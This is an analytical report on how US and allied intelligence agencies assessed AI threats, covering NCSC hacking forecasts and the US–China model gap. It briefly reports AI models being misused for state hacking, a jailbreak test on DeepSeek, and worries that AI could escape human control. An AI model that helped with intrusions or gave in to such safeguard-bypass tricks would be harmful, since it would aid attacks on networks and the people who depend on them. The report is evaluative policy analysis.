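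Nobody has published a figure for how much AI has added to North Korea's income from cybercrime. The 2026 assessment puts the country's takings from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crimes at at least $1 billion a year, and Gabbard told the Senate that its cryptocurrency thefts had probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. These totals cover all methods, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

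### Does AI make propaganda work better?

ODNI's judgments about influence operations describe what foreign propagandists do but seldom estimate whether anyone believes the propaganda. Two kinds of research address that question, and their findings differ.

Experiments suggest that AI-written propaganda can persuade people. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested how about 8,200 Americans responded to articles from real covert campaigns and to versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of those who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and nearly 44 percent of those who read the GPT-3 versions. GPT-3 could therefore write propaganda almost as persuasive as a professional's, at a fraction of the cost.

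But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, whereas real propagandists first have to get people's attention, and most fail. OpenAI's May 2024 report covered five covert operations with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The company rated none of them above two on a six-step scale of impact, where the lowest steps mean that posts stay within a few online communities and the highest mean that they provoke a policy response or violence. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products do little damage, but Graphika's 300-view videos also suggest that such operations have little impact.

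In September 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, ODNI officials told reporters that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country. They called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". This is a better judgment than those in the ATAs because it covers both what AI was doing and what it wasn't, and a foreign campaign that used AI to change many minds would have proved it wrong. The 2025 assessment didn't repeat this judgment.

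### Why did disinformation disappear from the 2026 assessment?

Defense One recalled two years later that officials talked readily about AI and propaganda at the hearings on the 2024 assessment. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence work in Ukraine. Brett Holmgren, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau, said generative AI would make election interference easier for countries and groups with few resources. William Burns, the CIA director, described AI-generated videos from the Arabian Peninsula meant to inspire lone attackers.

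The AI section of the 2026 assessment mentions that models can produce "realistic video and audio", but not that anyone might use them to deceive people. The assessment also lists disinformation among Russia's methods of pressure short of war, without mentioning AI. The terrorism pages report that in 2025 al-Qa'ida's branch in Yemen produced more propaganda calling for attacks in the West. They don't say whether AI was involved, although Burns had warned about videos from the same region.

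Most of the public argument has been about a related omission, foreign interference in US elections. When Senator Mark Warner asked about it, Gabbard said the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. In her opening statement, she had said the assessment's structure followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

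She also told Warner that the agencies were still watching for foreign threats to that year's midterm elections and had so far found none. That is a different explanation from leaving out a low-ranking threat to save space. Neither explains the omission of AI-generated disinformation very well, since the assessment has a prominent section on AI, and disinformation can have targets other than elections.

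Warner said the agencies left out foreign election interference because they could no longer speak honestly about it. He told reporters after the hearing that he had seen no decline in foreign efforts to interfere. He also complained that the agencies had not responded to the committee's requests for briefings, as Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) reported. Warner had access to classified material, but he was also a leading opposition member in an election year, and he didn't produce a suppressed draft or an analyst who had objected.

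A third explanation is that the government had cut much of the staff who worked on the problem. In August 2025 Gabbard announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the ODNI office that coordinated intelligence on foreign propaganda and election interference. She accused it of a "hyper-focus" on elections, according to The Journal. ODNI described the change as "refocusing" the centre and moving its core work and expertise elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* was much more critical, calling the centre the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations after the administration had closed related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department.

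Lost expertise can't fully explain the limited coverage. Many of the centre's responsibilities went to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the National Intelligence Council, according to Defense One (2026). The council, which drafts the ATA, took over the subject about seven months before it produced an edition that barely mentions it. Gabbard's account, that the assessment followed the administration's priorities, fits these facts best. It leaves open Warner's more serious charge, that analysts wanted to include the subject and their superiors stopped them.

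## What have British and other allied services said?

Britain has no equivalent of the ATA. Its agencies' public views on foreign AI are scattered through speeches, a parliamentary report and the publications of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. The NCSC has published three forecasts of how AI will help hackers. They are easier to check than almost anything in the US assessments, but the first two don't mention China.

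### A parliamentary report and some speeches

The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers who oversee the agencies, published a report of about 200 pages on China in July 2023. AI is a minor subject in it. The committee worried mostly about China acquiring British technology through universities, investment and theft, and it warned of a "nightmare scenario" in which China steals blueprints, sets standards and builds the products. ODNI had told Congress much the same in 2021. The committee took most of its evidence in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it could not assess Chinese language models.

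The heads of the three main agencies have mostly talked about what is at stake. In April 2021 Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, said leadership in important technologies was moving east. That November Richard Moore, then chief of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said Britain's adversaries were pouring money into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology because mastering them would give them leverage. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic service MI5, said the states that led in these fields would be able to shape everyone's future.

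None of the three said how far behind Chinese AI was, and neither did ODNI. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the vagueness well, at least by May 2024, when Fleming's successor, Anne Keast-Butler, said GCHQ was devoting more resources to China than to any other single mission.

Later speeches moved away from the idea of a race. McCallum said in October 2025 that states were using AI to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. He also discussed the danger that autonomous AI systems might escape human control, regardless of which country built them. Gabbard raised the same danger before the Senate five months later. Blaise Metreweli, Moore's successor, mainly warned about Russia in her first public speech, in December 2025.

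### January 2024: better phishing

The first of the forecasts, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024, when ODNI was finishing an assessment that said AI was entering its "industrial age". The NCSC drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. It tied its probability words to a published scale, the British counterpart of the US table, and included that scale in the document, which the ATA doesn't do:

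| British term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| remote chance | up to 5% |
| highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 25–35% |
| realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely, probable | 55–75% |
| highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95% or more |

The British probability bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the odds are 77 percent has to round up or down. They are also narrower than the American bands, where "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent.

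The NCSC ranked hackers by skill and resources, and left nationality out. Its top group was highly capable states. Below them it put other capable states together with organised criminals and the companies that sell hacking tools to governments, and at the bottom it put novices. For each group it estimated how much AI would help with the successive stages of a break-in over the next two years:

| Stage | Most capable states | Capable states, companies, organised crime | Novices |
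|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Writing malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Getting the data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

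(On the NCSC's scale, confusingly, plain "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift".)

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help hackers mainly with deception. Chatbots write fluent English, without the spelling mistakes that used to give phishing emails away, and this helps unskilled hackers more than skilled ones. The harder work of finding flaws and writing code to exploit them would still depend on human experts. The NCSC thought that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025", and that the most capable states were almost certainly best placed to achieve them because they had the money, the expertise and the stocks of existing malware to train models on.

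The document refers in different places to two years, eighteen months and 2025, so the forecast period could end in mid-2025 or January 2026. The whole forecast also assumes "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The NCSC was right to state this assumption, but it defined transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, and people could easily disagree about whether that happened in 2025.

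The forecast's main judgment was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. In the foreword to its annual review in late 2024, the NCSC (2024) reported that criminals were already using AI to do this, but that is the British government agreeing with its own forecast, not a measurement. The forecast also said that more numerous, more complex and more damaging attacks "will indicate" that hackers had learned to use AI well. This is a bad test, because attacks can get worse for many reasons. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the company about £196 million directly, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and would have been expensive whether or not the hackers used AI.

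The incident counts don't reliably show a trend either, because they can't all use the same definition. The NCSC had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents at the time of its previous annual review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, but Constantin gives only 80 for the year to August 2026. In April 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Britain was still handling four such incidents a week and that the rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, there were about 100 incidents between October and April alone, more than Constantin gives for the full year.

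The more specific judgments are easier to check. The judgment that advanced uses of AI were "unlikely before 2025" held up, since the best-documented case, the Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected, took place in September 2025. But that campaign counts against another judgment in the table, that AI would give even the best state hackers minimal help with moving through a network. Within twenty months of the NCSC's assessment, Claude was doing this for a state-sponsored group, along with most of the rest of the work. The forecast for novices has been more accurate. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller who apparently couldn't write ransomware without Claude's help and who offered it for $400 to $1,200. This fits both the "moderate uplift" forecast for novices and the NCSC's expectation that criminals would soon be selling AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

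### May 2025: flaws in the software

Sixteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* put less emphasis on phishing. It said the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps find software flaws and write code to exploit them. In 2024, the NCSC had seen only a realistic possibility that AI would help the most capable attackers do this.

This forecast is probably the best about AI in any of the public documents, British or American. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws, found with the help of AI, in a programming language that about 70 percent of websites depend on. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne said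 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The British government's trial of frontier models on its networks, planned as a four-week pilot, found hundreds of possible security problems.

These are all cases of defenders finding flaws, but the forecast was also that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase the number of attacks on systems that nobody had updated. This part of the forecast, which matters most to a hospital or a water company, had not visibly come true by November 2026, when Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discovery. There is still a year to go, and attackers may simply lag behind.

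The NCSC also judged it highly likely that AI would improve existing methods of attack rather than create new kinds. That has held so far. According to Constantin's account of the latest review, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and stolen accounts.

The NCSC's riskiest judgment was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance. The hackers who used Claude four months later still had to step in occasionally, so that case doesn't refute the forecast, but it does suggest that the odds should have been higher. In December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If a fully automated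 attack does come to light, people will probably disagree about whether it was "advanced".

The NCSC admitted in the same document that "technical surprise is likely", much as ODNI had warned about emerging technology in 2021.

The 2025 forecast doesn't name any country, company or model either, although DeepSeek had released R1 less than four months earlier. The omission matters most where the forecast discusses open-source models. The NCSC expected most hacking groups to repurpose commercial and open-source AI, and said that the release of capable open models probably made it easier to build hacking tools. By then, several of the best open-weight models were Chinese. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber emergency team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Chinese progress in AI can therefore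 affect British security even when no Chinese hacker is involved. The forecast misses this because it sorts attackers by skill and leaves out where their models come from.

### 2026: the NCSC names China

In April 2026 Horne told Sky News that models such as Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, were "warning shots". But he said he didn't consider AI a national security threat at present, because new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). ODNI had just given AI its own heading near the front of its 2026 assessment. The two agencies were looking at much the same models, but Horne was asking whether AI had changed how break-ins work, while ODNI was concerned with armies, economies and machines that escape human control.

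The tone soon changed. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. Martin quotes its warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months." That is blunter than anything about AI and hacking in the ATA published three months earlier, although the United States belongs to the alliance. Part of the reason must be the audience, because a cyber alert is meant to make companies act, and they don't act on hedged phrases like "has the potential to".

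The same month, Horne gave the annual security lecture at RUSI, a London defence think tank. He said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May, and that it believed about three-quarters had links to states. He also gave an early version of the next forecast, that attackers would use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's summary of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, describes this as "likely", but ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying "highly likely". On the NCSC's scale, "likely" means 55–75 percent and "highly likely" means 80–90 percent.

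The third forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028 and was published in November 2026 alongside the annual review. According to the review, two developments are each "highly likely" by 2028: someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.

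The ransomware judgment is a good forecast because it gives a date, a target, a method and a probability. If no such attack has happened by the end of 2028, the NCSC will have been wrong or unlucky. The judgment about states is much weaker than it sounds. In January 2024 the NCSC had already written that every type of hacker, including states, was using AI to some degree, and in October 2025 it said the same specifically about hackers linked to Beijing, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. The judgment therefore depends on what "routinely" means, and a Chinese group that was already drafting every phishing email with a chatbot would arguably have met that standard before the NCSC set it.

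In the speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne said China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned to use AI" against British infrastructure. This ranking was new. ODNI had ranked China on AI and on hacking in March, but in separate sections.

As in the 2025 ATA, the probability word applies to only part of the sentence, in this case China's intent. Horne gave no probability for "best positioned" and did not say what put China in that position. It could be the quality of Chinese models, but it could as easily be the number and skill of Chinese hackers, who can use American models as well as their own. The 2024 forecast had listed expertise, data and resources as what a state needs. Horne was therefore ranking who could do the most damage to Britain with AI, and it would be a mistake to quote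 this as a British judgment that Chinese AI is the best after America's.

The forecast that gives a date is about ransomware, which is mainly a criminal business, and it doesn't name a country. Some of the coverage blurred this. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, opened with the coming attack on infrastructure and added that China was probably the best equipped to conduct "such operations".

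China's state-run Global Times answered the same day. Guo and Li (2026), in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who called the British claims grandstanding and said that Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. Guo and Li also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. None of this is evidence about what Chinese hackers can do, but it does draw attention to a limit of Horne's ranking, which compared only Britain's adversaries. If the ranking had included the United States, a different country might have been "best positioned".

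Horne also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the British scale, and given the problems with the incident counts, it is hard to see what number would show whether a rise was unprecedented.

| NCSC judgment | Stated odds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | 95% or more | Plausible, but nobody has measured AI's share |
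| 2024: more advanced uses arrive before 2025 | 25–35% | No well-documented case in time |
| 2024: minimal help for top states in moving through networks | None given | Too low, on the evidence of one campaign |
| 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is AI's most significant effect on hacking | 80–90% | Right about finding; exploitation had not visibly risen |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | Open, and the odds look too low |
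| 2026: AI-powered ransomware hits critical infrastructure by 2028 | 80–90% | Open |
| 2026: China, Russia and others use AI routinely by 2028 | 80–90% | Open, but "routinely" has no definition |

### Canada, Australia and the European services

Canada's Cyber Centre, which does roughly the NCSC's job, made one of the few public judgments about how effective foreign use of AI would be. In March 2025, ahead of a general election, it assessed that China, Russia and Iran would very likely use AI tools to try to interfere, but that disinformation or any AI-enabled activity was very unlikely to fundamentally undermine the vote. In the ATA, ODNI has judged whether foreign states will try to use AI in this way, but not whether they will succeed. Canadian officials had a particular election to protect and might have needed to reassure voters, which gave them good reason to estimate effects as well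 as attempts.

The Cyber Centre also described China collecting billions of pieces of data on politicians and ordinary people around the world, which AI lets its analysts search quickly. David Vigneault, then director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, had made a related argument about TikTok in May 2024, saying that China was gathering personal data worldwide and using it to develop AI. He didn't say how much such data improves Chinese models, and it's not obvious that it helps much with general-purpose models, which developers train mostly on text from the internet.

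Mike Burgess, head of the Australian security service ASIO, looked ahead to 2030 in his February 2025 threat assessment. He expected AI to enable deepfakes and disinformation that would erode trust in institutions. He focused on AI's effects on Australian society and said little about which country would build it. The Australian government had been more specific two weeks earlier, when it banned DeepSeek from its devices on the advice of its security agencies, citing an unacceptable security risk.

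The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, focused on hardware. Its April 2024 annual report said that Chinese spies had targeted Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime companies to strengthen China's armed forces. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so Dutch services are well placed to see what China is trying to acquire. They have less reason than the Americans to assess what Chinese laboratories do with the chips.

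Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service warns in its 2026 yearbook that China's DeepSeek chatbot hides information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers. This is a more pressing concern than the model's mathematical ability for a small country that worries constantly about foreign influence.

In December 2025, Denmark's Defence Intelligence Service wrote that the United States was using its economic and technological strength to exert power, including over allies. It wasn't writing about AI in particular, but to a Danish analyst the leading American models are foreign technology too, and Washington could exploit any dependence on them.

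### Taiwan tests the apps

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published the most concrete public work on Chinese models by any of these services. Together with the police and the investigation bureau, it examined five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. The first part of the review checked each app against 15 indicators of poor data security, such as whether it collected screenshots or asked for the user's location. Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight.

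In the second part, the reviewers looked at what the models wrote. They found that the models followed Beijing's position in answers on Taiwan, avoided certain politically sensitive words, and could produce code for attacking computer networks.

Anyone with a phone and some technical skill can repeat these tests, which is unusual for an intelligence finding. The scores cover only Chinese apps, so they don't show whether American ones would pass. They also don't measure how good the models are. DeepSeek, the best known of the five abroad, had the fewest failures, but that doesn't show how close it was to the leading American models.

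### What the allies add to the US texts

None of these statements estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones, in months or by any other measure. The ATA has the same shortcoming. The smaller services would find such an estimate difficult, but GCHQ presumably would not, and all of them had access to DeepSeek's open weights.

US and allied governments differ considerably in whether they name Chinese models. Within about a year of R1's release, Taiwan and Estonia had named some and Australia's government had banned one by name, but ODNI named none in 2025 or 2026. The reason seems to be a difference in remit. Taiwan and Australia were telling people which apps to avoid, which requires naming them, while Congress hadn't asked ODNI for that advice. Access to evidence can't explain the difference, because the apps were free to download in Washington too. Policy may have played a part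 in 2026, when the US assessment was milder about China in general, but it explains less about 2025, when the assessment was harsh and still named no Chinese models.

The cyber agencies did name a model when they thought it important, and it was American. Horne discussed Mythos, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* names Claude Mythos Preview as one of the new models attracting attention from security experts. Here the evidence does seem to be the reason, since the agencies were worried about software that finds flaws at scale and the example they had came from Anthropic. They didn't present this as a comparison of countries. Still, allied agencies chose an American product in the spring of 2026 to show their public how dangerous the newest AI could be to computer networks, and that choice is better evidence of who was ahead than most of the official rankings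 are.

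## How well did the assessments track what Chinese models could do?

Several organisations outside the intelligence services, including one in the US government, have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones. By their estimates, the best Chinese language models were at least ten months behind at the information cut-off for the 2024 assessment, three to six months behind at the 2025 cut-off, and seven or eight months behind at the 2026 cut-off. Nearly everything ODNI wrote about China's standing in AI fits these estimates, but most of it would also have fit very different ones.

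### Three ways to measure a lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model. It measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting differences of up to one point as ties. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that set a record on this scale was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

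In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, put the US lead at about eight months. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. CAISI fits these values to a large grid of results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

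The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, compared American and Chinese models using ratings from a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 9.26 percent in January 2024 and by 1.70 percent in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

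These percentages are easy to misread because the ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so only the difference in points between two models is meaningful. If the 2.7 percent also comes from these ratings, which were then around 1,500 for the top models, it equals about 40 points, and visitors would prefer the American model in about 56 votes out of 100. That difference is small, but it measures which chatbot people like, and people can like two chatbots almost equally even when only one can complete a week's worth of programming work.

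The choice of tests also strongly affects how large the gap appears. CAISI's evaluation would have found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 if it had used only exam questions. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on hard science questions, and 96 percent to 99 on a mathematics contest. But it scored only 44 percent to 78 on converting programs from one computer language to another, and 32 percent to 71 on hacking challenges.

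DeepSeek's report on V4 made it look about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two private ones that developers can't easily train for.

### The gap at each cut-off

The months in this table come from Epoch's scores, and the percentages from Stanford's index.

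| Cut-off | Best US models | Best Chinese models | Months behind | Percentage gap | ODNI on Chinese language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2023 | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | GLM-130B | No estimate | – | Nothing |
| 22 January 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen-72B, Yi-34B | At least 10 | 9.3 | Nothing on their quality |
| 18 March 2025 | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | 3–6 | 1.7 | A boom in their number |
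| 14 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | 7–8 | 2.7 | China is second in AI overall |

The 2023 row is the least certain. Tsinghua University had released GLM-130B in August 2022, and its developers reported slightly better results than the original GPT-3 from 2020. That suggests a lag of about two years, but Epoch has no Chinese score for that date.

By the 2024 assessment's cut-off, GPT-4 had been out for ten months and no Chinese model had matched it. The first Chinese model to pass it on Epoch's scale did so in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release, the longest gap Epoch has measured. The assessment, which called Chinese companies "world leaders" in voice and image recognition, therefore appeared when the lag in Chinese language models was close to its longest.

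The 2025 row shows why a gap in months is always a little arbitrary. DeepSeek R1 scores 139.3. Epoch AI gives 136.6 to OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and 142.7 to o1, from December 2024. No American record falls between those two, so R1 was either six or three months behind on 18 March 2025, depending on which one it is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes this problem and prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' results and measure the distance between the lines, which is roughly what CAISI does.

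By March 2026 the gap had widened again. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 148.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7. GPT-5 had passed Kimi's score in August 2025, seven months before the cut-off. The top American score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 9.5-point gap equals about eight months of progress.

Epoch AI has also published a lower figure. In May 2026 it calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is nearly the same comparison. But Epoch put the average gap at eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The four-month figure presumably results from how Epoch pairs the models, and the gap in points seems a safer guide.

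All these measures count a model from the day the public can use it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, but didn't release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed o3's score in January 2026, nine months after o3's release but thirteen months after OpenAI first demonstrated it. An intelligence agency trying to judge who was ahead would want to know about unreleased models on both sides, which public benchmarks don't cover.

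### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in the last week of December 2024. Its technical report said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, a weakened design for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. It reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, and it published the method and the weights.

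A week later investors panicked, fearing that if a little-known company could match OpenAI for under $6 million, perhaps nobody needed so many expensive chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) attributes a $1 trillion fall in the value of US technology stocks to DeepSeek. Nvidia alone lost about $590 billion in market value on 27 January, then the largest one-day loss for any company, but it had more than recovered by the summer.

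The $5.6 million figure covered less than many headlines implied. It was the cost of V3's final training run and left out R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on AI chips over its history. Newspapers often made an unfair comparison between the cost of one training run and American companies' total spending on data centres.

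DeepSeek's saving was still real. Epoch estimates that V3 took about a sixth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and an updated V3 from March 2025 scores about ten points higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that costs were falling across the industry. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for much less money but not the tiny fraction people were quoting. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, but his estimate of the lag is within the range that Epoch and CAISI have since found.

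In September 2025, CAISI published the first official US evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were behind on almost all of them. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model also did similar work to DeepSeek's at a 35 percent lower cost on average. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

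The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." They are weaker evidence than he suggested of how R1 compared with American models in January 2025, because CAISI compared R1, by then eight months old, with GPT-5, which was less than two months old. The finding on cost no longer held by May 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

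CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. But a month after its release in November 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own release, according to CAISI.

Between the 2024 and 2025 cut-offs, a period of almost fourteen months, the American lead shrank from at least ten months to between three and six. That was the largest change in any of these intervals and the most important news about Chinese AI that an assessment could have given Congress in March 2025. The 2024 edition had not warned that Chinese language models might catch up quickly. The 2025 edition accurately described a boom in the number of models, but it contained less information about the gap than the financial press did.

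### From March to December 2026

The gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed to 6 percent in June, from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence measure that the news site ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company said came close to Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

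British and American government testers found Kimi K3 much further behind at hacking. In their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It also did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the month before. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking was shrinking that year.

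By the autumn, published figures for the gap between Chinese and US AI contradicted one another. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Two months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28 percent.

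Much of that difference comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one, according to Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision was fair because completing long, difficult work now matters more than answering questions.

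Estimates in months also vary. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level that an American model had set. It also puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, a smaller gap than in Qi's figures. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by three to nine months. The upper half of that range looks more likely because the leading American models have been improving faster. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, 16 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score in March.

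A model that lags by some months can still do harm, which matters more in a threat assessment than in a ranking of models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from August, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Theft, distillation and home-grown research

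ODNI told Congress in 2024 and 2025 that China was using theft, among other means, to speed up its technological progress. Chinese companies and spies have certainly tried to take American AI technology, but it is much less clear how much of China's progress this explains.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he took described the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres, but nobody has connected them to any leading Chinese model, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

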